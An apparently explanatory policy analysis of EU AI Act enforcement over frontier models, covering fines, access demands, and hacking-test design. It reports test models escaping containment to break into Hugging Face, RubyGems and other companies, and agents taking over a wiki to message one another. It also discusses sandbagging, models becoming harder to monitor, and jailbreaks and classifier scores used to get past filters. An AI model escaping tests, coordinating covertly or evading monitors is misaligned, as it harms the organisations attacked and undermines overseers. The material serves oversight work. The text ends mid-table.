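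### Changes, withdrawal and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk at EU level if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. For a model that helps people break into networks, the Commission might ask for stronger filters or tighter checks on who can use the model. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

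Under Article 93, the Commission makes "requests", but it can fine a provider that ignores one. Recalling a model is easier if its weights are closed, because a company that has published the weights cannot delete other people's copies.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

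The Commission's power to order interim measures looks more open to legal challenge than its power to demand access to weights. The regulation relies on two articles of the Act that call for detailed rules on evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for these models, fails to comply with an information request or gives misleading answers, ignores a measure requested under Article 93, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access without proving that the model is dangerous.

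The provider has rights at this stage. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see every document that the findings mention, except for other people's business secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the Commission's file without redactions, except for internal documents. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, including the rights to be informed, to be heard and to challenge decisions. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

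The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. If the offence continues, the five years start when it stops. Formal steps such as a request for access restart the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### What happens if a provider refuses?

Suppose Norrmark, a fictional Canadian company, had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in 2026. It has signed the Code, and in January 2027 it starts selling a model in the EU. In its Model Report, Norrmark acknowledges that the model can write exploits but concludes that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

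Some members of the Scientific Panel try the model through ordinary accounts and get past its refusals in an afternoon. The panel votes 38 to 22 to issue an alert. The AI Office holds a dialogue with Norrmark and asks how well the model performed in hacking tests without its safeguards, but Norrmark calls the results a trade secret.

The Commission then sends a formal request for the results under Article 91. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse, since the Act obliges the Commission to keep such information confidential. Norrmark sends a two-page summary. If the summary is incomplete, the company can already be fined for it, but the Commission decides to test the model rather than argue about the summary.

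The AI Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission adopts a decision under Article 92. It can rely on both grounds, because the documents were insufficient and the alert points to a systemic risk. It requests access within 20 working days to the version without safeguards, through a programming interface with a stated minimum speed and logging switched off. It does not ask for the weights, since it can run these tests without them. Norrmark offers an ordinary customer account instead and lets the deadline pass.

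The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. Norrmark replies within the time limit that an unprotected version is too dangerous to share with anyone. The Commission answers that its testers would use the model on Norrmark's own servers, finds that the refusal was intentional, and considers what fine to impose.

Three percent of €20 billion is €600 million, which is the maximum fine because it is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, the share of Norrmark's revenue that comes from Europe doesn't affect the maximum. If only €1 billion came from Europe, the maximum fine would equal more than seven months of European sales.

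The actual fine could be much lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, as well as Norrmark's commitments under the Code, and keep the fine proportionate. Article 101 does not specify whether the misleading summary and the refusal would share one €600 million ceiling or have one each.

Even after the fine, the Commission would not have the model. It could not easily order Norrmark to reduce the risk, because Article 93 makes that power depend on the results of an evaluation, and Norrmark has prevented the evaluation. The text sets no such condition on the power to restrict or withdraw a model, so the Commission could ask Norrmark to stop selling the model in the EU, though it would have to show that this was necessary without any test results of its own. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company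 refuses to comply, but it sets no rate. For a company of this size, the threat of losing the European market may well be more persuasive than the fine.

### No approval before release

Norrmark did not need the Commission's permission to start selling its model in January. Articles 90 to 93 do not make the provider of a general-purpose model wait for an evaluation or for the Commission's consent before release. A new medicine, by contrast, needs an authorisation before anyone can sell it in the EU. Press coverage has sometimes suggested that AI models face a similar requirement. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported in August that the Commission could demand to evaluate models "before regional release", and that American companies now faced "pre-release review" on both sides of the Atlantic.

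A provider must notify the Commission that its model is in the systemic-risk category. If it has signed the Code, it must also hand over its framework and its Model Report. It can then release the model without waiting for a reply. To stop the release under the emergency power, the Commission would need to show urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, and it might have to do so before receiving the full Model Report.

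## Do those powers cover unreleased models and accidents during testing?

Norrmark, the fictional company that refused to let the Commission test its model, was already selling that model in the EU. The law is much less clear about a model that a company has shared with only a few partners or nobody. Most of the AI Act's duties for these models apply to providers that have placed a model "on the market" in the EU. That probably includes a restricted release like that of Mythos but not a new model that never leaves the company, though the Commission takes a broader view. Accidents during testing are the hardest case, and the Commission spent the second half of 2026 questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about several of them. By early December it had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

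### What counts as the market

Under Article 3 of the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require the company to offer the model to the public.

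The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, give examples such as selling access through an API, publishing the weights for download, and building the model into a chatbot. They show how the Commission intends to apply the Act but do not bind the courts.

Two provisions protect work done before release. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. The exclusion in Article 2(8) has limits, however. The research must comply with other EU law, and "testing in real world conditions" is not exempt. (The Act has a separate exclusion for national security.)

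### A model for chosen partners

Anthropic seems to have placed Mythos on the market. It could argue otherwise because it never made the model generally available, but that argument is weak. Organisations in several EU countries reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June, and Anthropic had set a price for participants who used up their free credits. Giving them access looks like supply in the course of a commercial activity, and it would count even if nobody had paid.

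A better argument is that a preview is still a test. The Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product law in general, says that a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not yet placed them on the market. Anthropic might have a case if it had lent Mythos to three banks for a fortnight and asked them to report problems with the model. But Glasswing's members were using Mythos to look for flaws in their own software, which is ordinary use of the product.

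ENISA's access is a less certain example because a public agency testing a model may not count as a customer, but this hardly matters if even one European company has an account.

The date of the first European account matters more. Glasswing's launch partners were all American, so Mythos Preview may not have been on the EU market between April and June, unless those partners used it in their European offices. If it wasn't, the Commission would have had little legal claim to the model in the weeks when it first sought access, even if its enforcement powers had already been in force.

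*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing heise, reported that in September the Commission would not comment on which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. If Mythos 5 is on the market, the AI Office could demand access to it under Article 92 once it had grounds for an evaluation, so the Office's apparent lack of access would be partly its own choice.

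### A model used only inside the company

A company may use a model internally for months, for example to write software or to help train the next model. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law.

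In its guidelines, the Commission draws the converse conclusion that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens European customers' messages for signs of abuse would therefore probably fall under the Act, while one that only helps engineers in California tidy up office software would not. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next product is harder to classify, because it is certainly useful for providing the product, but whether it is "essential" is debatable.

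The guidelines also treat later versions of a model as the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training on huge amounts of data, and includes any further training by the same company. Suppose Norrmark takes the model it already sells, trains it to be better at hacking and keeps the improved version in-house. Under the guidelines, this is still the model on the market, so the duties cover it. If Norrmark instead starts a new pre-training run, the result is a new model, which it has not yet placed on any market.

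The Commission believes the duties cover the new model too. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that they apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this view good support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it, and Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission during training. Some duties would also make little sense if they began at release. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, said companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. It would also make little sense to protect the weights only from release, because a copy stolen a week earlier would be much the same as the released version.

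The Code of Practice takes the same approach. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not settled how the AI Office could use its powers over a model still being tested. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. The wording of the definition supports his doubts. If a model under development is not a "general-purpose AI model" until its release, it is hard to see how duties for providers of such models can apply to it. Several of the remedies also make sense only for a product on the market, since a company cannot recall a model it has not released.

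Even some supporters of the Commission's powers describe them as powers over models on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office could restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". He thought the office mainly lacked political backing, resources and expertise.

The two sides' readings can be partly reconciled if the duties take effect at release but also cover the period before it. When Norrmark starts selling its new model, it would have to show that it had managed the risks since the start of training, and the Commission could examine how the company had contained the model during tests. Until then, the Commission could enforce very little. This reading seems the most defensible because it gives some effect to both the word "development" in Article 55 and the research exclusion.

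But if Norrmark had a serious accident with the new model and then scrapped it, the duties might never apply. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said in Soares's article that market restrictions have a related problem, because providers can say that they have shut down the model in question and are using a different one. He thought it more important to ask which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators might require limits on a model's internet access until the company had fixed its safety problems.

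### The incidents disclosed in July

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code. Euronews' *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (2026) covered the disclosure on 22 July. On 30 July, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

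Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. An official quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said they had done so "bilaterally" but did not say how far in advance. The officials were expecting more information. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, they said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally".

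The research exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The models attacked live systems, but nobody planned a trial on Hugging Face, so these tests would meet the definition only on a broad reading. A court could adopt that reading and decide that the exclusion no longer applies once a test escapes into the real world.

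The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on the EU market, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. It could then ask whether the company involved had properly assessed and reduced the risk. Under its guidelines, the same would apply to an unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a released model. The answer may therefore differ between OpenAI and Anthropic, or even between the Claude models involved.

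The timing of the intrusions could also make it harder for the Commission to impose fines. The providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed the intrusions. A company could argue that a fine for conduct before that date would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate containment of later tests.

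There may well be later cases to examine. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

### Which accidents must a company report?

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model might break into a company's server and leave without causing any of these. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

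Another incident involving OpenAI shows how uncertain the threshold is. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Its spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

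In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Soares said the Act required OpenAI to file one, while Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's caution seems right given the Act's definition, at least until more is known about what harm the models did.

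It is still odd that OpenAI reported the wiki and not RubyGems. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and several kinds of serious harm. An intrusion into a software service looks more like a breach than 18,000 posts on an abandoned site do. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the wiki fits neither category cleanly.

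### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it sent two sets of information requests. Virkkunen described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The security requests went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, though Virkkunen would not name the developers. The Commission asked how they protected their models and physical infrastructure, including how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of their models after release.

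The Commission sent the copyright requests to more than 30 companies. Many had not published a summary of their training data, which the Act requires, and some had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. The Commission can learn little from these requests about whether a model is dangerous.

Some coverage merged the copyright and security requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, and linked the requests to the recent hacking incidents. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright requests alone, so it is not evidence that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about security. The number of companies that received the security questions is not public.

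OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received the Commission's requests. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

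### The questions in October and November

On 9 October the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the intrusions and asked whether they had hit any EU-based organisations.

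Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on whether developers can still monitor their models, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns conditions inside the company, where the Act's reach is most uncertain.

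Constantin reported that lawyers soon objected, arguing that the research exclusion puts testing outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

The Commission can ask about the tests before settling that question. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so they are providers regardless of the status of the models they were testing, and Article 91 lets the Commission request information it needs to assess their compliance. A company could object that the Commission does not need details of exempt research for that purpose. But the Commission can hardly know whether the research was exempt until it learns which models were involved and whether they were already on the market.

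In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were new formal requests under Article 91 or follow-up questions to the October requests.

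Whether an intrusion had effects in the EU matters legally because the Commission's powers to investigate and reduce systemic risks concern risks "at Union level". The Commission would have a weaker case if the intrusion harmed only American companies. But because the Act covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, the Commission could reply that the same model might just as easily have attacked a European hospital.

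### No formal proceedings by early December

On 4 December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had therefore not opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. Several headlines in October had described it as investigating the companies, which was true only in a loose sense. The spokesperson's statement also implies that there was no Article 92 evaluation of either company's models over these incidents. ENISA was testing models from both companies, but under voluntary arrangements.

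Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exclusion.

If the Commission relies on that theory, the companies will probably invoke the exclusion, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far it extends. The Commission could instead, for example, fine a company for answering one of its requests incompletely. Such a fine would be easier to defend, but it would leave open whether a company has to contain an unreleased model properly.

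The Commission could also order an evaluation under Article 92 if it found the replies insufficient. To find out how the models got out in July, the AI Office would need the companies' logs and a close look at their test systems, not just API access.

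## What access does a tester need, and how can it be given safely?

An ordinary API account can be enough for the AI Office to prove that a model can break into a network, though not to find out how the models got out of their tests in July. A model that takes over a cyber range has shown that it can break in, regardless of what is in the company's files. Testers need deeper access mainly when the model fails, because its outputs alone often don't show why.

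Deeper access also puts more secrets at risk. The company's model or methods could leak, and so could the tester's tasks.

### What each kind of access shows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, by how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see. It treats company information and time separately from model access, because more of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, some hidden flaws in a model are very hard to find from outside, even for a tester who has all the documents.

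With black-box access, the tester sends text to the model and reads the replies. A criminal with a customer account would use the model the same way, so these tests show how much help the criminal could get with the filters on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this level of access, because the results are concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. Black-box access reveals little of the company's intellectual property, but every task the tester sends ends up on the company's servers.

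A test that finds no problem is harder to interpret, because a tester working from outside the model can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the result depends on which ones they choose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers who can see inside a model can attack it more strongly and interpret it more thoroughly. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the minimum level of access can still be insufficient for a rigorous audit.

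A tester also needs to make many attempts, because a model that is capable of an attack can fail several times by chance. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20 chance of taking over a simulated company network on each attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and needs 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. An ordinary account may not allow so many long attempts, because companies limit how fast customers can use a model.

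Safeguards-off access is meant to prevent refusals. The company gives the tester a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, and switches off the classifiers (the programs that filter questions and answers).

Without a helpful-only version of the model, someone has to decide how to count refusals. OpenAI counted them as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Suppose a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 20 and refuses 50. OpenAI's method gives a score of 80%, while counting refusals as failures gives 30%. OpenAI's method is more cautious when testing for a dangerous ability, but the true score could be anywhere between the two. A helpful-only version would attempt most of the 50 refused tasks, which would largely close the gap.

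The main risk of giving testers a model without safeguards is misuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use this "helpful-only" model to carry out a real cyberattack. Testing this version also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can show why an attack failed. Perhaps the model missed the weak password, or found it and then spent three hours trying to get a broken tool to work. The model may also have written that the network looked like a simulation, which would cast doubt on the result. However, the written reasoning is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer, and it may be getting less useful. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable.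 The company worries that a rival could train its own model on leaked reasoning.

Testers can learn more by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. They might supply a few thousand solved hacking exercises and have the company's system train the model on them. This is the closest a test comes to showing what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do, and it matters even more if the company plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. If the fine-tuned model succeeds at hacking tests, though, it can be hard to tell whether the training uncovered an ability or taught a new one. The exercises, and any methods the testers found for removing refusals, would help criminals if they leaked.

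Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's calculations, including log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or fragment. If a model asked to name the one flawed function in a program gets it right 2% of the time, a tester who only reads answers will see the right one about once in 50 tries, while the log-probabilities can reveal the 2% straight away. They help much less with a long attack, in which the model writes thousands of words and many routes could work. They can also reveal a detail of the model's design. A model calculates the probabilities of all possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough log-probabilities can work out how long that list is.

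White-box access adds activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, and gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. In a hacking test, their main use would be to check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Testers could tell the model to fail on purpose, record its activations, and look for the same pattern when it fails in the cyber range. A match would suggest sandbagging but not prove it, because a model that underperforms without being told to may not show the same pattern as one following an instruction. White-box access also makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

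A company can offer many white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on its servers, which reduces what a tester gains from having a copy of them. A copy is most useful to a security service that refuses to connect its replica of the national grid to a foreign company's computers. The tester can't use the copy to examine the company's account checks, because they are not part of the model. If the copy leaked, the harm would be as great as if someone had stolen the model from the company.

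Testers can learn things from a company's documents and staff that they can't learn by testing its model, such as whether their tasks were in the training data, whether the company's own hackers got better results, and who can copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access. It covers code, training data, internal test results and how the company runs the model. Interviews are useful because staff may not have followed the written procedure for a release. But documents are only indirect evidence of what the model can do. They can also expose the company's security arrangements, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

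### How much access outsiders usually get

The EU's Code of Practice says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify exactly what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The first, which they consider the minimum under the Code, combines black-box access, including to helpful-only versions and written reasoning, with limited company information. The second, which they think would suit a model with a big jump in ability, adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities. The third adds access to the model's internals and full internal test reports.

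They believe companies could already offer the second level without much security risk. This is plausible because OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune models and see log-probabilities, though no company seems to have offered everything in the second level at once. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on a closed-weight model, so the evidence that it finds more dangers comes from open models, whose internals anyone can examine.

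The biggest shortfall in testers' access is time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Such short access is a serious problem for hacking tests because a badly configured tool can ruin days of work.

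Access to safeguards has been better. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers assigned to particular messages. With those scores, a tester can see whether rewording a request made it look less suspicious, and so find a way past the classifier much faster than by guessing.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. A first-level audit uses API access and lasts from a few weeks to a few months. It can show that a model writes working exploits, but it can't reveal abilities that take skill to draw out, and the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes months, includes staff interviews, repeats some of the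 company's own tests, and might cost $1 million or more. These sums are small for a company that makes frontier models, so the shortage of skilled auditors and companies' reluctance to share secrets are probably bigger obstacles than money.

### Ways to protect both sides' secrets

Remote access is the simplest arrangement. The model stays on the company's servers, and the testers get accounts that expire automatically and allow only what the test requires. The company logs who connected and what they did, which discourages misuse but can also reveal what is being tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. A workable compromise could be for the company to log only who connected and how much computing they used, while the testers keep a sealed record of what they asked. An arbitrator could open that record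 if the company suspected misuse.

Some material is too sensitive to send anywhere. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated spaces where a small, separate team reads confidential files. An AI company could set one up for testers to read its internal test reports or work on activations. It would screen and escort visitors and provide computers with no wireless connection. This protects the company well but suits the testers less, because they have to work on the company's machines, and a security service could not bring its replica of the national grid.

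In principle, hardware can protect both the company's model and the testers' tasks. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The company loads its model and the testers load their tasks in encrypted form. Both sides can verify which program is running, and the enclave releases only the results they agreed on. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, on Nvidia H100 chips. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, the two had used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A long hacking test would be harder, because the model has to exchange thousands of messages with a simulated network, which must either fit inside the enclave or have a secure link to it.

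If a company considers its model too dangerous for any outsider to handle with the safeguards off, its own staff could run the outsider's tests while observers watch. This keeps the model very safe, but it reveals the tasks to the company, and the observers have to trust that the staff loaded the right model and made a real effort. This approach would suit a repeat of the company's own tests better than new, secret ones.

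Resident teams work inside the company for months or years. They can watch training runs, ask staff questions informally, and notice problems that nobody would think to put in a report. They may also grow friendly with the people they are supposed to check. Financial auditors face the same danger. One of their remedies, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI, is a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits. A government could also rotate the members of a resident team every year or so, though each new member would need time to learn how the company works.

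### Hungary's proposal for resident teams

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who could join a company's work during development and testing to assess the risks. They could intervene if necessary, even slowing or stopping the development of a model they judged dangerous. Bede (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444 that Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on 1 December as he arrived at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels. He wanted the EU to go beyond studies and ministerial statements and seek an international agreement.

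No company or other government appears to have responded publicly to the paper by early December, though companies and governments had already taken positions on the general idea. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That suggests some support for compulsory checks, but those governments may not want EU officials to be able to stop a training run.

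Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for outside evaluators in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Martino Lena notes that only days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand. Tanács said an Amodei essay contained proposals similar to Hungary's, but argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

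He has a point, since a company that invites evaluators in can later ask them to leave. But FAST would need a legal basis that the EU does not clearly have. Article 92 of the AI Act can give the Commission's testers as much access as a company's employees have, but only for a particular evaluation, not permanently. It would be harder to find a basis in the Act for the power to stop development, because it is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models.

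Location is another difficulty, because the companies behind Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are American. A European team hosted by them in San Francisco would depend on the US government as well as on the companies. The US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 in June, and an EU team there would presumably have lost access too, unless the order had exempted it.

Martino Lena has a different worry. Even with full access, any outside tester would still judge models by standards that the companies had set, such as how much risk is acceptable or when to stop testing. She suggests that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which such judgements arise, so that companies have to explain each one. This would help a resident team, which could otherwise spend months confirming that a company had followed its own lenient rules.

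### Terms to agree before the test

Testers want as much time as possible before release, but the company may still be changing the model. If a test begins a month early, its results can apply to a version nobody will use. The simplest remedy is to start early and repeat a sample of the tasks on the final version.

Computing can cost less than staff. An agent rereads much of its previous work at every step, so it takes in far more text than it writes. Suppose one attempt on a simulated network uses 20 million tokens of input and one million of output. At the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, that attempt would cost $625, and 60 would cost $37,500. Testing on harder networks could cost several times as much. If the company provides the computing free, the agreement should fix the amount of computing in advance, so that the company cannot reduce it when the results start to look bad.

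Staff vetting has to cover both espionage and conflicts of interest. Many specialists own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other shareholders take part if they disclose their holdings, since excluding them all could leave too few people. Nationality can also matter, because export controls may prevent foreign citizens from seeing some of a company's information.

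A confidentiality agreement should specify what the testers may tell other public bodies. If it covers everything they learn, a tester who finds a serious danger may be unable to warn the regulator. The agreement should also include a quick way to settle disputes, because a ten-day dispute over access would take up most of a two-week test.

Keeping test tasks out of training data takes both promises from the company and technical measures. Testers can put a unique string of random characters, called a canary, in every file, which an honest company can use to filter the files out. If a later model can complete the string, it was probably trained on those files, but a model that can't complete it may still have been. Testers should also hold back some tasks and replace the ones they have used.

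Simulated networks often run ordinary commercial software, so a hacking test may find a real flaw in it. The testers, the AI company and anyone who can read the logs may then know how to attack thousands of organisations. The agreement should name one person to tell the software's maker, set a deadline, and forbid everybody else to use or share the flaw in the meantime. Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law, each member state has a coordinator who can help if the maker does not respond.

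The right to publish matters most when the findings are embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, with a shortened or redacted version for the public. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The published version should also state what access the testers had, since a finding of no dangerous ability is weaker evidence after three days with a customer account than after a month with the safeguards off. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

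### A two-week hacking test

Suppose Norrmark, after its dispute with the Commission, agrees to let a public body test its next model before release. The body wants to know whether the model could take over a medium-sized company's network on its own, and whether Norrmark's safeguards would stop a customer from using it that way. The body has ten working days, half of what the Code considers appropriate, so it has to do as much as possible beforehand.

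The AI Office assigns six people. It could find that many, since Pisonero Hernández reports that its safety unit has more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. They would still be a noticeable share of the unit. In the preceding weeks, they build a range of 30 machines and try it out with a model already on sale. Norrmark sends them its best agent program so that weak tools don't hold its model back. Norrmark doesn't share its own test results until later, so that they don't influence the testers' expectations.

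The range has no connection to the internet. The agent program runs on a separate machine and exchanges text with Norrmark's servers through a relay that the machines in the range cannot reach. After the July intrusions, a public body would find it hard to explain an escape from its own test.

The testers spend the first two days on trial attempts with the safeguards off, reading the model's reasoning and fixing whatever has gone wrong. They then stop making changes and, from day three to day six, run 60 attempts of up to ten hours each. These could take 600 hours in total, and four days have only 96, so Norrmark has to allow at least seven attempts to run at once.

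On days seven and eight, the testers switch to the version customers will get. They try to get its help with each stage of a break-in, using jailbreaks and requests split into harmless-looking parts. They also send it a few hundred short prompts, each many times, and record how often each answer comes up. After release, they will repeat these prompts through an ordinary account opened under another name. A clear change in the pattern of answers means that the model has changed.

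On day nine, two of them visit a secure room at Norrmark to read its internal hacking results and interview the people who produced them. On day ten the team drafts its findings, and Norrmark checks the facts.

Suppose all 60 attempts fail, and the testers cannot get past the filters either. Each conclusion depends on a different kind of access:

| Access | Conclusion that would fail without it |
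|---|---|
| Safeguards-off version | With these tools, the model probably takes over the range in fewer than 5% of attempts. Without this version, the failures might simply be refusals. |
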